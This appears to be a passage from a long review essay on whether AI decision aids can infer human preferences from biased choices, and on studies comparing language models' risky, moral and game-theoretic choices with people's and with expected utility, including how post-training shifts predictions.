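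Abandoning expected utility may not resolve the conflict either. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop it. The mathematics shows that she can't consistently combine refusing small bets, being willing to take sensible large risks, and following expected utility over total wealth, but it doesn't show which of these she should give up.

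### Can behaviour show which choices are mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a decision aid cannot learn what someone really wants just by watching her, however long it watches. They model a person as a *reward function* R, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

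Very different pairs produce the same π. The table applies three of their constructions to the woman who refuses the small bet.

| Account of her behaviour | Reward function | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | The same numbers with a minus sign | Picks the lowest reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 for everything | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward |

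If the rational account is right, she wants to refuse the bet and an aid should leave her alone. If the anti-rational account is right, she is refusing a bet she wants to take. If the habit account is right, she has no preference for an aid to serve. Nobody believes these accounts of a real person, but a more sensible account also has a reversed version. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel.

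Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what this woman would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. A perfect simulator of her would have the same knowledge, but that knowledge wouldn't show which of her choices an aid should correct.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that yields her behaviour must contain enough information to generate π. Once a program generates π, a few more lines turn it into any of the three accounts in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Reversing a sensible account takes only a double negation, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original. These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, which the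 paper defines as one that can express such operations briefly.

They also conjecture, less convincingly, that the sensible account is much more complex than the simplest ones. They point out that it would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including why an anchor changes what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But if people do have aims and pursue them with faulty methods, a long description of those aims and faults might still be the shortest one that produces their behaviour. Simplicity would then help rule out the empty accounts, but not the reversed twin, which is about as short as the original however complex the original is.

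In practice, we can dismiss the anti-rational account by assuming that people usually do what is better for them by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can rule it out. They call them *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as rational or worth wanting, and we can't get them from observation alone. The common choice in machine learning is *noisy rationality*, which assumes that people choose an action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Better actions are then more likely, and mistakes are random. This method fails when mistakes are systematic. If a customer stays on an expensive tariff year after year, we would wrongly infer that she likes paying more.

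Researchers can instead build particular biases into the planner, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the list of biases. If a designer lists ordinary patience as a bias, or leaves out a real one, more data will make the aid more confident in the wrong answer.

Asking the person is another source of evidence. If she drops a choice as soon as she learns the true odds, it probably rested on a false belief. But her answers and later choices are also behaviour, and using them as evidence means assuming they reflect her aims better than the original choice did. That seems a fair assumption for most questions of fact, but it is less secure for attitudes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the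 questions.

### The dispute over standards

Psychologists have argued over these assumptions for decades. Kahneman and Tversky judged people's answers against probability theory and rules of consistent choice. Gerd Gigerenzer objected that these standards are often too narrow. He argued that probability theory doesn't give a single right answer about a one-off event, and that simple rules of thumb can work well in the settings where people use them. He also stressed that some errors shrink when people see the same information as counts, like the 9 ill people among 108 positive results above, instead of percentages. The two sides published an exchange in 1996, which *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) cites in its review of the "rationality debate."

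Stanovich groups the objections to findings of human irrationality into four explanations for an answer that looks wrong. A decision aid would need to respond differently to each.

| Explanation | Sensible response from an aid |
| --- | --- |
| The person made a slip | Point it out |
| The calculation is beyond human capacity | Do the calculation |
| The researcher applied the wrong standard | Leave the answer alone |
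| The person understood the task differently | Find out which question she is answering |

Differences between people offer some help in telling these apart. Random slips on one task shouldn't predict slips on another. If people who reason well in general also tend to give the textbook answer, that is some evidence that the textbook is right. This evidence is modest. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at about 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligence accounts for roughly 4% to 12% of the variation. More intelligent people may also have had more lessons in the textbook answer. And we can't infer from a correlation on probability tasks whether someone should turn down an unfair split.

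*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) changes the standard of rationality by treating human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. Someone who estimates a number by starting from a convenient figure and adjusting it for a few seconds will often stop too close to that figure. Stopping there can be rational if a better estimate would take more time and effort than it is worth. Many apparent biases might therefore be sensible uses of limited resources. Armstrong and Mindermann see some promise in this idea but think it would be extremely hard to use for recovering what people want, partly because it assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

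Even where such an account correctly explains a person's answer, it's a poor reason for an aid to repeat that answer. A language model can do a long calculation in seconds, so someone who was rational to take a shortcut when working alone may be better off with the exact figure once she has help.

### Preference purification

Economists who design policies around human biases often hope to avoid imposing their own values by working out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this approach *preference purification*. It treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the preferences behind them. In an influential version by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, these are the preferences a person would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A decision aid that claims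 to advise people "as they would advise themselves" relies on a similar idea.

Infante and colleagues test it by imagining Joe, an ordinary man who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is worth more to him, Infante and colleagues see no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking whichever is nearer the front. In that case, Joe may have no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an aid to discover.

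They object that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychological shell, without explaining how that agent thinks. One method they criticize is meant for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers conflict with expected utility theory. The method uses the answers to estimate how strongly the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, resets both to the values that expected utility requires, and chooses the treatment the patient would prefer with those corrected values.

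The Allais paradox shows a possible problem with the doctors' method. In one situation, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many take the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second, a combination that expected utility theory rules out. The step from 99% to certainty seems to matter more to them than the step from 10% to 11%. The doctors' method would treat this as a distorted probability and correct it. But people facing these questions have just read the probabilities and can report them correctly, so they don't hold the false belief that their choices suggest.

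Hausman disputed the criticism, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification differently, basing it on structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, instead of on a flawless process of reasoning inside her. This defence doesn't require an inner agent, but when two choices conflict, coherence alone doesn't determine which one an aid should change.

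The critique is strongest for choices with no outside measure of success, such as the choice between cake and fruit. It gives little reason to leave errors about base rates or energy bills uncorrected, and Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial.

### Advice when the standard is in dispute

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a foundation of expected utility theory, made the common pair of choices when he first saw the Allais problem. He then rewrote all four options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

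| Ticket | Certain $500,000 | Its alternative | 11% chance of $500,000 | Its alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage picks, so he decided they shouldn't affect his choice. The rows for tickets 1 to 11 are the same in both situations. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his answer in the second situation and felt he had corrected an error.

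A decision aid can similarly show its user both descriptions side by side, explain why a standard theory treats them as equivalent, and ask whether she still wants to choose differently. In the disease problem, it would state that 200 people live and 400 die under one programme, and describe the gamble just as fully. For the small bet, it could show what her caution would imply about larger bets.

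An aid that presents only Savage's table isn't neutral. Savage used the 10-in-11 gamble to settle the conflict, but Infante and colleagues see no reason why his reasoning must lead to the only correct answer. Another person might trust her preference for the larger prize and give up the certain $500,000 instead. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais problem in 1974, as Armstrong and Mindermann recount, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The aid is therefore likely to persuade some people who would have decided differently after hearing another argument. It should also present the case for keeping the original choices.

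Asking also takes time, and few people want a long discussion before they choose a snack. An aid can reasonably ask only when the stakes are high and the answer would change the recommendation. It can correct a wrong probability or find the cheapest tariff without asking.

The doctor with the unconscious patient cannot ask what the patient wants, so she has to choose a treatment using conflicting survey answers, and expected utility may be the most workable way to do it. Infante and colleagues have no objection if she describes this as *regularisation*, adjusting untidy data to fit the model she has decided to use, but they reject the further claim that the adjusted preferences were already the patient's own.

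## Are current models closer to people or to the rational standard?

Whether current models are closer to people or to the rational standard depends on the task, the model, and whether the model reasons before it answers. When models from 2024 reasoned step by step about a choice between gambles, the strongest nearly always picked the option with the higher expected value, which people do much less reliably. When the same models answered without reasoning first, their choices didn't closely match either people's choices or expected value. On some questions about preferences, models give the most common human answer, and in moral dilemmas they can show a human bias more strongly than people do.

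### Choosing between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people on 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large dataset of choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. In two prediction tasks, the models predicted either one person's choice or the share of people choosing each option. In a simulation task, the models made the choice themselves. The prompt asked either for an immediate answer or for *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering.

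The table shows how well the models' predictions of one person's choice correlated with people's actual choices and with a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value (EV). People's actual choices correlated with that rule at 0.48.

| Model | At once: people | At once: EV | After reasoning: people | After reasoning: EV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
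| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | not run | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The simulation task gave much the same result. With reasoning, GPT-4o's own choices correlated 0.93 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices.

The published error figures make the gap easier to picture. They imply that GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted the higher-value option in about 97% of problems, whereas most people chose it in only about 74%. (The 0.48 appears to describe the majority's choice in each problem, while the correlations between models and people use the exact shares, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

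Reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it, but it increased the mean squared error for three of them. A model that gives the same answer on every run in effect predicts that either everyone or nobody will choose an option, but real groups usually split. The reported figures imply that the share of people choosing an option had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so predicting an even split for every problem would give a mean squared error of roughly 0.05. GPT-4o's error after reasoning was 0.16. When the researchers asked it for the percentage of people choosing each option, its error fell to 0.13, still well above the error from predicting an even split. A researcher could use these models to guess which gambles will be more popular, but not how much more popular they will be.

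The immediate answers also matched human bias poorly. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions. The best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4-Turbo weighed probabilities correctly in most cases and ignored them in the rest. People distort probabilities, but they don't usually treat a 1% chance and a 99% chance as the same.

The wording of the prompts may have led the models to predict more rational choices than they otherwise would. The prompts described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which seems to encourage a calculation of expected value. They also included the bonus rule, under which the person would receive 10% of any winnings, and nothing if the result was negative. Under that rule, the option with the higher expected value doesn't always give the higher average bonus. Suppose one machine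 pays $20 for certain and another gives an even chance of winning or losing $100. The first has the higher expected value, $20 against $0, but its bonus is only $2, while the second pays a bonus of $10 half the time, an average of $5. If participants understood the rule, some of their departures from expected value were sensible.

Changing the description of the person had little effect. GPT-4o's reasoned predictions for men and women of three age groups had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with expected value and 0.53 to 0.55 with people's real choices. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict a monkey's choices instead, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87 and the correlation with people's choices rose to 0.63. The model could evidently make less rational predictions that were closer to human behaviour, but it didn't do so when the prompt described a person.

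One appendix table conflicts with the main result. It gives a correlation of only 0.54 between GPT-4o's reasoned predictions and expected value when the model runs without randomness. This may be a copying error, because the next table gives the same number as the correlation with people, and the results for men and women support the higher correlation in the main result.

### Inferring what people want

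The same models matched people closely when the task was to interpret someone else's choices. Liu and colleagues adapted a 2017 experiment in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of coloured candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. For example, taking a bag with one black candy suggests a strong liking for black if the alternative was a bag with four other colours, but it suggests nothing if there was no other bag.

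A rational observer can solve this by assuming noisy rationality and using Bayes' law to work out which values would make the observed choice likely. Participants' rankings correlated 0.98 with the rankings this method produces. The models couldn't rank 47 choices at once, so the researchers had them compare all 1,081 pairs and built a ranking from the results. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with the human one when the model used reasoning and 0.65 when it didn't.

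A harder version replaced the bags of candy with sets of electric shocks. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's and at most 0.74 with those of a rational method. Where people departed from the rational method, the model apparently tended to depart from it in a similar way.

Both people and current models interpret other people's choices as more rational than they are. This could make a poor simulation look convincing, because a reader who expects people to choose sensibly won't notice that the simulated participants are too sensible. Argyle and colleagues' test of whether readers can tell a model's text from a person's would not catch this error.

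The 0.97 figure offers limited reassurance about using models for advice, because it measures agreement with other observers and the experiment did not record what the choosers actually liked. A decision aid that interprets choices this way could mistake systematic errors for preferences, as in the earlier example of energy tariffs.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that models can be close to people on one kind of question and close to the rational standard on another. They asked 12 models from four families 16 questions from classic psychology experiments, 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten tested for biases in beliefs, such as base-rate neglect and anchoring.

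The researchers sorted each response as rational, human-like or neither. In one question, someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Someone who has received $2,000 then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the final amount is either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Taking the sure amount both times counts as rational. Taking the sure gain but gambling to avoid the sure loss counts as human-like, because it is the most common human pattern. Everything else counts as neither, including gambling both times, although that is just as consistent as taking the sure amount both times.

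The table shows the number of questions on which the largest model in each family gave mostly one kind of response.

| Model | Preferences: mostly human-like (of 6) | Preferences: mostly rational (of 6) | Beliefs: mostly rational (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The contrast was sharper in newer models than in their predecessors. The newer ones were 27 percentage points more likely to give a human-like response about preferences and 41 points more likely to give a rational one about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the change in preferences, but they did not test this.

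Larger models were also 24 points more rational than smaller ones about beliefs. On preferences, they were 33 points less likely to be rational, but the 22-point rise in human-like responses was not statistically significant, so some of the lost rationality may not have made them more like people. The comparison of sizes is uncertain because the researchers treated GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o is newer and scores higher on the general knowledge test they list.

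The label "human-like" also overstates how well these models simulate people. All four models in the table showed ambiguity aversion in all 100 runs, and each run counted as a match because it gave the most common human answer. But if 70% of people give that answer, a simulator that always gives it overstates its frequency by 30 percentage points. Most of the scores for individual questions were close to 0% or 100%, so these models often got the direction of the bias right, but their answers barely varied between runs.

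Bini and colleagues also used a forecasting task, in which participants see a chart of a random series and predict its next values. In such a series, part of each deviation from the average carries over to the next step. If 20% carries over, a value 50 above average should lead to a forecast 10 above average. People tend to forecast as if more carries over than actually does. Smaller models made the same error, while larger ones were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead. But the larger models became biased when they forecast five steps ahead, or when the prompt gave them the formula behind the series. Such extra information doesn't change people's forecasts, so a model's error can resemble a human one but depend on different factors.

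### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction to take on a role changed how rationally models responded only slightly. Asking the 12 models to act as rational investors who use expected utility raised their average share of rational responses by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the rise on beliefs was only marginally significant. Asking them to act as real-world retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences and made no clear difference on beliefs.

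More detailed instructions did not help. On three questions about prospect theory, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which produced no reliable improvement. Adding a summary of the biases that prospect theory describes, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, reduced rational responses by 29 points and increased human-like ones by about 20, compared with the rational-investor sentence alone. In Bose's benchmark, naming an experiment could also bring out a bias that was otherwise absent. Describing a bias to a model may make it more likely to show the bias, even if the prompt calls it an error.

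The response template may have limited the effect of these prompts, because it made the models give their choice before writing any reasoning. Liu and colleagues saw a large shift towards expected value when the reasoning came first. The two studies used different questions, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the order alone, but a test of advice should probably let the model reason before it chooses.

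### More biased than people

Models can also be more biased than people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 US adults on 22 realistic dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants, usually endorsing inaction. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants.

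In a follow-up with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same result. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias that people did not share. Such a model could answer "no" when a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake and again when she asks whether to keep quiet about it, which would be contradictory advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more realistic cases, where human participants showed neither.

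The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* bears on both uses of a model. In it, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave advice under some prompts and emulated a research participant under others.

Models don't always show more omission bias than people, though. In the vaccine experiment described earlier, digital twins showed far less. This may be because the vaccine problem gives numbers to compare, while the moral dilemmas involve rules against doing harm. The studies also used different models and prompts.

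Superficial features of the prompt may also produce such results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. A tendency to answer "no" is a similar problem. Researchers should therefore measure omission bias with some questions where "no" means not acting and others where it means acting, so that they don't mistake this tendency for a preference for inaction.

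Exaggeration also appears outside moral questions. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared models with people in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People cooperate more when the game might continue, since the other player could retaliate later. Models did too, but they also cooperated more when the prompt described a game that could continue and then set the chance of another round to zero, which is the same as playing once. They seem to have responded to the mention of future rounds instead of the incentives.

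### Differences between model families

The choice of model can matter more than the difference between people and the rational standard. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0, so defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does.

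The game lasted ten rounds. In the last round, nobody can punish a defection, so a player who cares only about points should defect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

| Player | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
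| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% |
| People | about 37% in one-shot games | 10–20% |

The human figure of 37% comes from single-round games, so it is a poor comparison for the models' overall rates. The last round is a fairer comparison. In that round, Claude cooperated much more than people do, and the other two models almost never cooperated. The three models would average about 20%, which is at the top of the human range, even though none of them behaved like people.

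Families differed much less on other tasks, with all 25 models scoring fairly similarly on coordination and on reasoning about opponents' moves. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money, close to the human average of 40%, so a model that does well in one game may not do well in another.

A new version can also reverse a model family's behaviour. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. A researcher who has checked one version against people would need to repeat the check after an upgrade.

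Other studies of games disagree about how well models match people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports the match its title describes. But *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some small open models approached the human cooperation rate for part of a game but did not reproduce how people's cooperation changes over time. Qwen cooperated in every round, whether or not it kept the same partner. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people. These differences do not all run in the same direction, since cooperation and equilibrium play are opposites in the prisoner's dilemma.

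### Do the results hold for models released in 2026?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bini and colleagues tested any model released after 2024, so their studies leave the question open for gambles and for the split between preferences and beliefs. The *reasoning models* of 2026, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, may answer the same questions differently.

Results from newer models are mixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model from 2025, showed almost no framing effect in Bose's benchmark unless the prompt named the experiment, which is consistent with models moving towards the rational standard. But in Zhang and Ma's study, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced most of the human effects when it answered as particular people, while the other models did not. The difference could come from the persona, the tasks or the models.

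Affonso's games include models from early 2026, and the results changed from one model generation to the next. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado found that reasoning models consistently cooperated less than models without explicit reasoning. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning ability did, so reasoning alone doesn't predict how a new model will play.

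Model size is also an unreliable guide to whether a model is closer to people or to the rational standard. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models, including some reasoning models, and found average bias rates between 17.8% and 57.3%, with larger models tending to show less bias. But most of the eight biases they tested concern beliefs, and Bini and colleagues also found larger models more rational on beliefs. Prospect theory, which concerns preferences, was among the harder biases for models to avoid. A model's average over all eight could therefore improve even if its attitude to risk became more human-like.

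### Which use suffers?

Simulation and advice require opposite changes to a model only when its bias effect *b* lies between zero and the human effect *h*. If *b* is larger than *h* or has the opposite sign, the same correction improves both. Affonso cites moral-decision experiments that found an omission bias of 45 percentage points in models and 5 in people. Reducing the models' effect to 5 points would eliminate the error in simulation and cut the error in advice from 45 points to 5.

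| Result | Simulating people | Giving advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoned choices follow expected value almost every time | Bad | Good, if the user wants the highest average payoff |
| Immediate choices between gambles follow neither people nor expected value closely | Bad | Bad |
| Answers about beliefs are mostly rational | Bad where people make errors | Good |
| Answers about preferences match the most common human answer almost every time | Right direction, too little spread | Bad if the choices conflict, unclear if they reflect a reasonable attitude |
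| Omission bias is stronger than in people, and models favour "no" | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperation depends on the developer and version | Bad without a new check for each model | Bad if the user's own aims should decide |

The results that are bad for both uses are the easiest to act on, because developers can fix them without deciding which role a model should serve. But fixing them doesn't guarantee good advice. As Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) put it in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. For example, a model that answered "no" to every patient would be consistent across wordings of a probability but useless to anyone who needed treatment.

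## What does post-training do to a model's picture of human behaviour?

Post-training seems to make models worse at predicting what people do in long games, where each move depends on earlier ones. On single questions, it tends to improve predictions when most people agree and worsen them when people are evenly split. Most studies that simulate people use only post-trained models, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training, which requires comparing each model with the base model it came from.

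### Predicting 10,050 decisions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, using 120 pairs from 23 model families. Both models in each pair predicted decisions that people had made in four kinds of game.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base wins | Post-trained wins |
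| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of money that may lose value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale and may lie about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or leave for another trader | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

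The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

For each decision, the prompt gave the rules and history of the game and stopped just before the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If it gives "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, the predicted chance of acceptance is 60%, because the two total 90% and 54 is 60% of 90. Shapira and colleagues correlated these predictions with what people did and counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor. In bargaining, for example, the correlation was 0.45 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.03 for the post-trained version.

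Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. This count excludes comparisons in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Across all 480 comparisons, base models still won by 380 to 100.

A model could win a comparison without predicting people well. At least one model reached a correlation of 0.5 in only 4 of the 480 comparisons. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because single decisions are partly unpredictable.

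Prompt format is another possible explanation for the base models' advantage. Developers train chatbots on prompts with markers that separate the user's words from the model's, but train base models mostly on plain text. The main comparison gave each model its usual format, and base models won by 9.7 to 1. They won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chatbot format. Format may therefore explain some of the original advantage, but not most of it.

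When the prompt asked what a participant had decided, base models still won by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that post-trained models were choosing for themselves instead of predicting someone else. Across ten wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in those two games. Other wordings failed because the base models no longer gave the permitted answers enough probability, so using a base model this way requires a rigid prompt.

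The number of wins overstates the independent evidence, since every pair predicted the same set of decisions and 32 of the 120 pairs come from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families. Their advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

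The study covers only models whose weights are public, up to about 72 billion parameters, because the developers of closed models don't release the base versions. The people in the study played against language models, usually without knowing it, and may bargain differently when the other player is human.

### Where post-trained models predict better

The result reversed when people had no history to react to. Post-trained models won by 57 to 14 on matrix games played only once and by 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries. They also won in the first round of the long games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. From the second round on, base models won the same three games by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8.

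Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a *normative bias*, a tendency to predict what people approve of instead of what they do. This bias would improve predictions when people behave as theory recommends and worsen them when people bluff or retaliate. As evidence, they compared predictions for the single-round games with the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions.

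The results for single-round games have an unexplained inconsistency. The appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in these games, and none is above 0.16. If those numbers are right, the rule that removes pairs with correlations below 0.3 should have removed every pair, but the study reports 71 remaining. The appendix may contain the wrong figures. Until someone resolves this, the lotteries and the first rounds are safer evidence.

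The lottery result also varies by family. Post-training raised Yi-34B's correlation with people's choices from 0.48 to 0.82, but lowered Qwen2-72B's from 0.81 to 0.72. Among the 29 Qwen pairs that meet the study's criteria, the published correlations are higher for the base model in 19 pairs, higher for the post-trained model in 7, and tied after rounding in 3. A researcher can't assume that post-training improves the match with people's lottery choices without checking the particular model.

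The reversal after the first round may have a simpler explanation than approval. In the persuasion and matrix games, later prompts show the same person's earlier choices, and a model trained only to continue text may be better at predicting that someone who has bought eight times in a row will buy again. This explanation fits bargaining less well, because the game ends as soon as someone accepts, so the history contains only refusals. Researchers could test it by removing the person's own choices from the history and keeping the opponent's. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of long games favours base models.

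### How rewards can narrow a model's answers

Shapira and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on reward training. The developer trains the language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which stands in for human raters, and penalizes it for drifting away from the base model. Without the penalty, the model could stop producing ordinary language and produce whatever text scored best.

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives answer x, r(x) the answer's reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible result is

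π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the probabilities shift further from their original values.

Suppose the base model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, as people do, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 60/40 = 1.5 to about 11.1, so the post-trained model gives A about 92% of the time and B about 8%.

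| Base model's split, A to B | A's reward minus B's | β | Split after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 to 40 |
| 60 to 40 | 1 | 2 | 71 to 29 |
| 60 to 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 92 to 8 |
| 40 to 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 83 to 17 |

The change from 60/40 to 92/8 hides most of the disagreement, even though the raters disagreed too. Under the formula that reward models commonly use, a reward gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters prefer A. So 40% of people choose B and about 27% of raters prefer it, but only 8% of the model's answers are B.

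The last row shows how the same process can hide behaviour that most people engage in but raters disapprove of. If 60% of players retaliate after an unfair offer and raters prefer the forgiving reply, the trained model would retaliate only 17% of the time. Someone using it to simulate the game would conclude that most players forgive.

However, the formula describes the ideal outcome of one kind of training, and real training only approximates it. The formula also applies to whichever answers earn the rewards, so if raters ask how many players would retaliate and reward accurate estimates, training pushes the model towards the truth. Whether a preference for forgiving replies carries over into forecasts of other people's behaviour is an empirical question, and Shapira and colleagues did not measure rewards or compare stages of training. They do argue against general damage to the models'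 knowledge, because damaged models should also have lost on lotteries and single-round games. Training could still have damaged only their use of long histories.

### When people agree and when they don't

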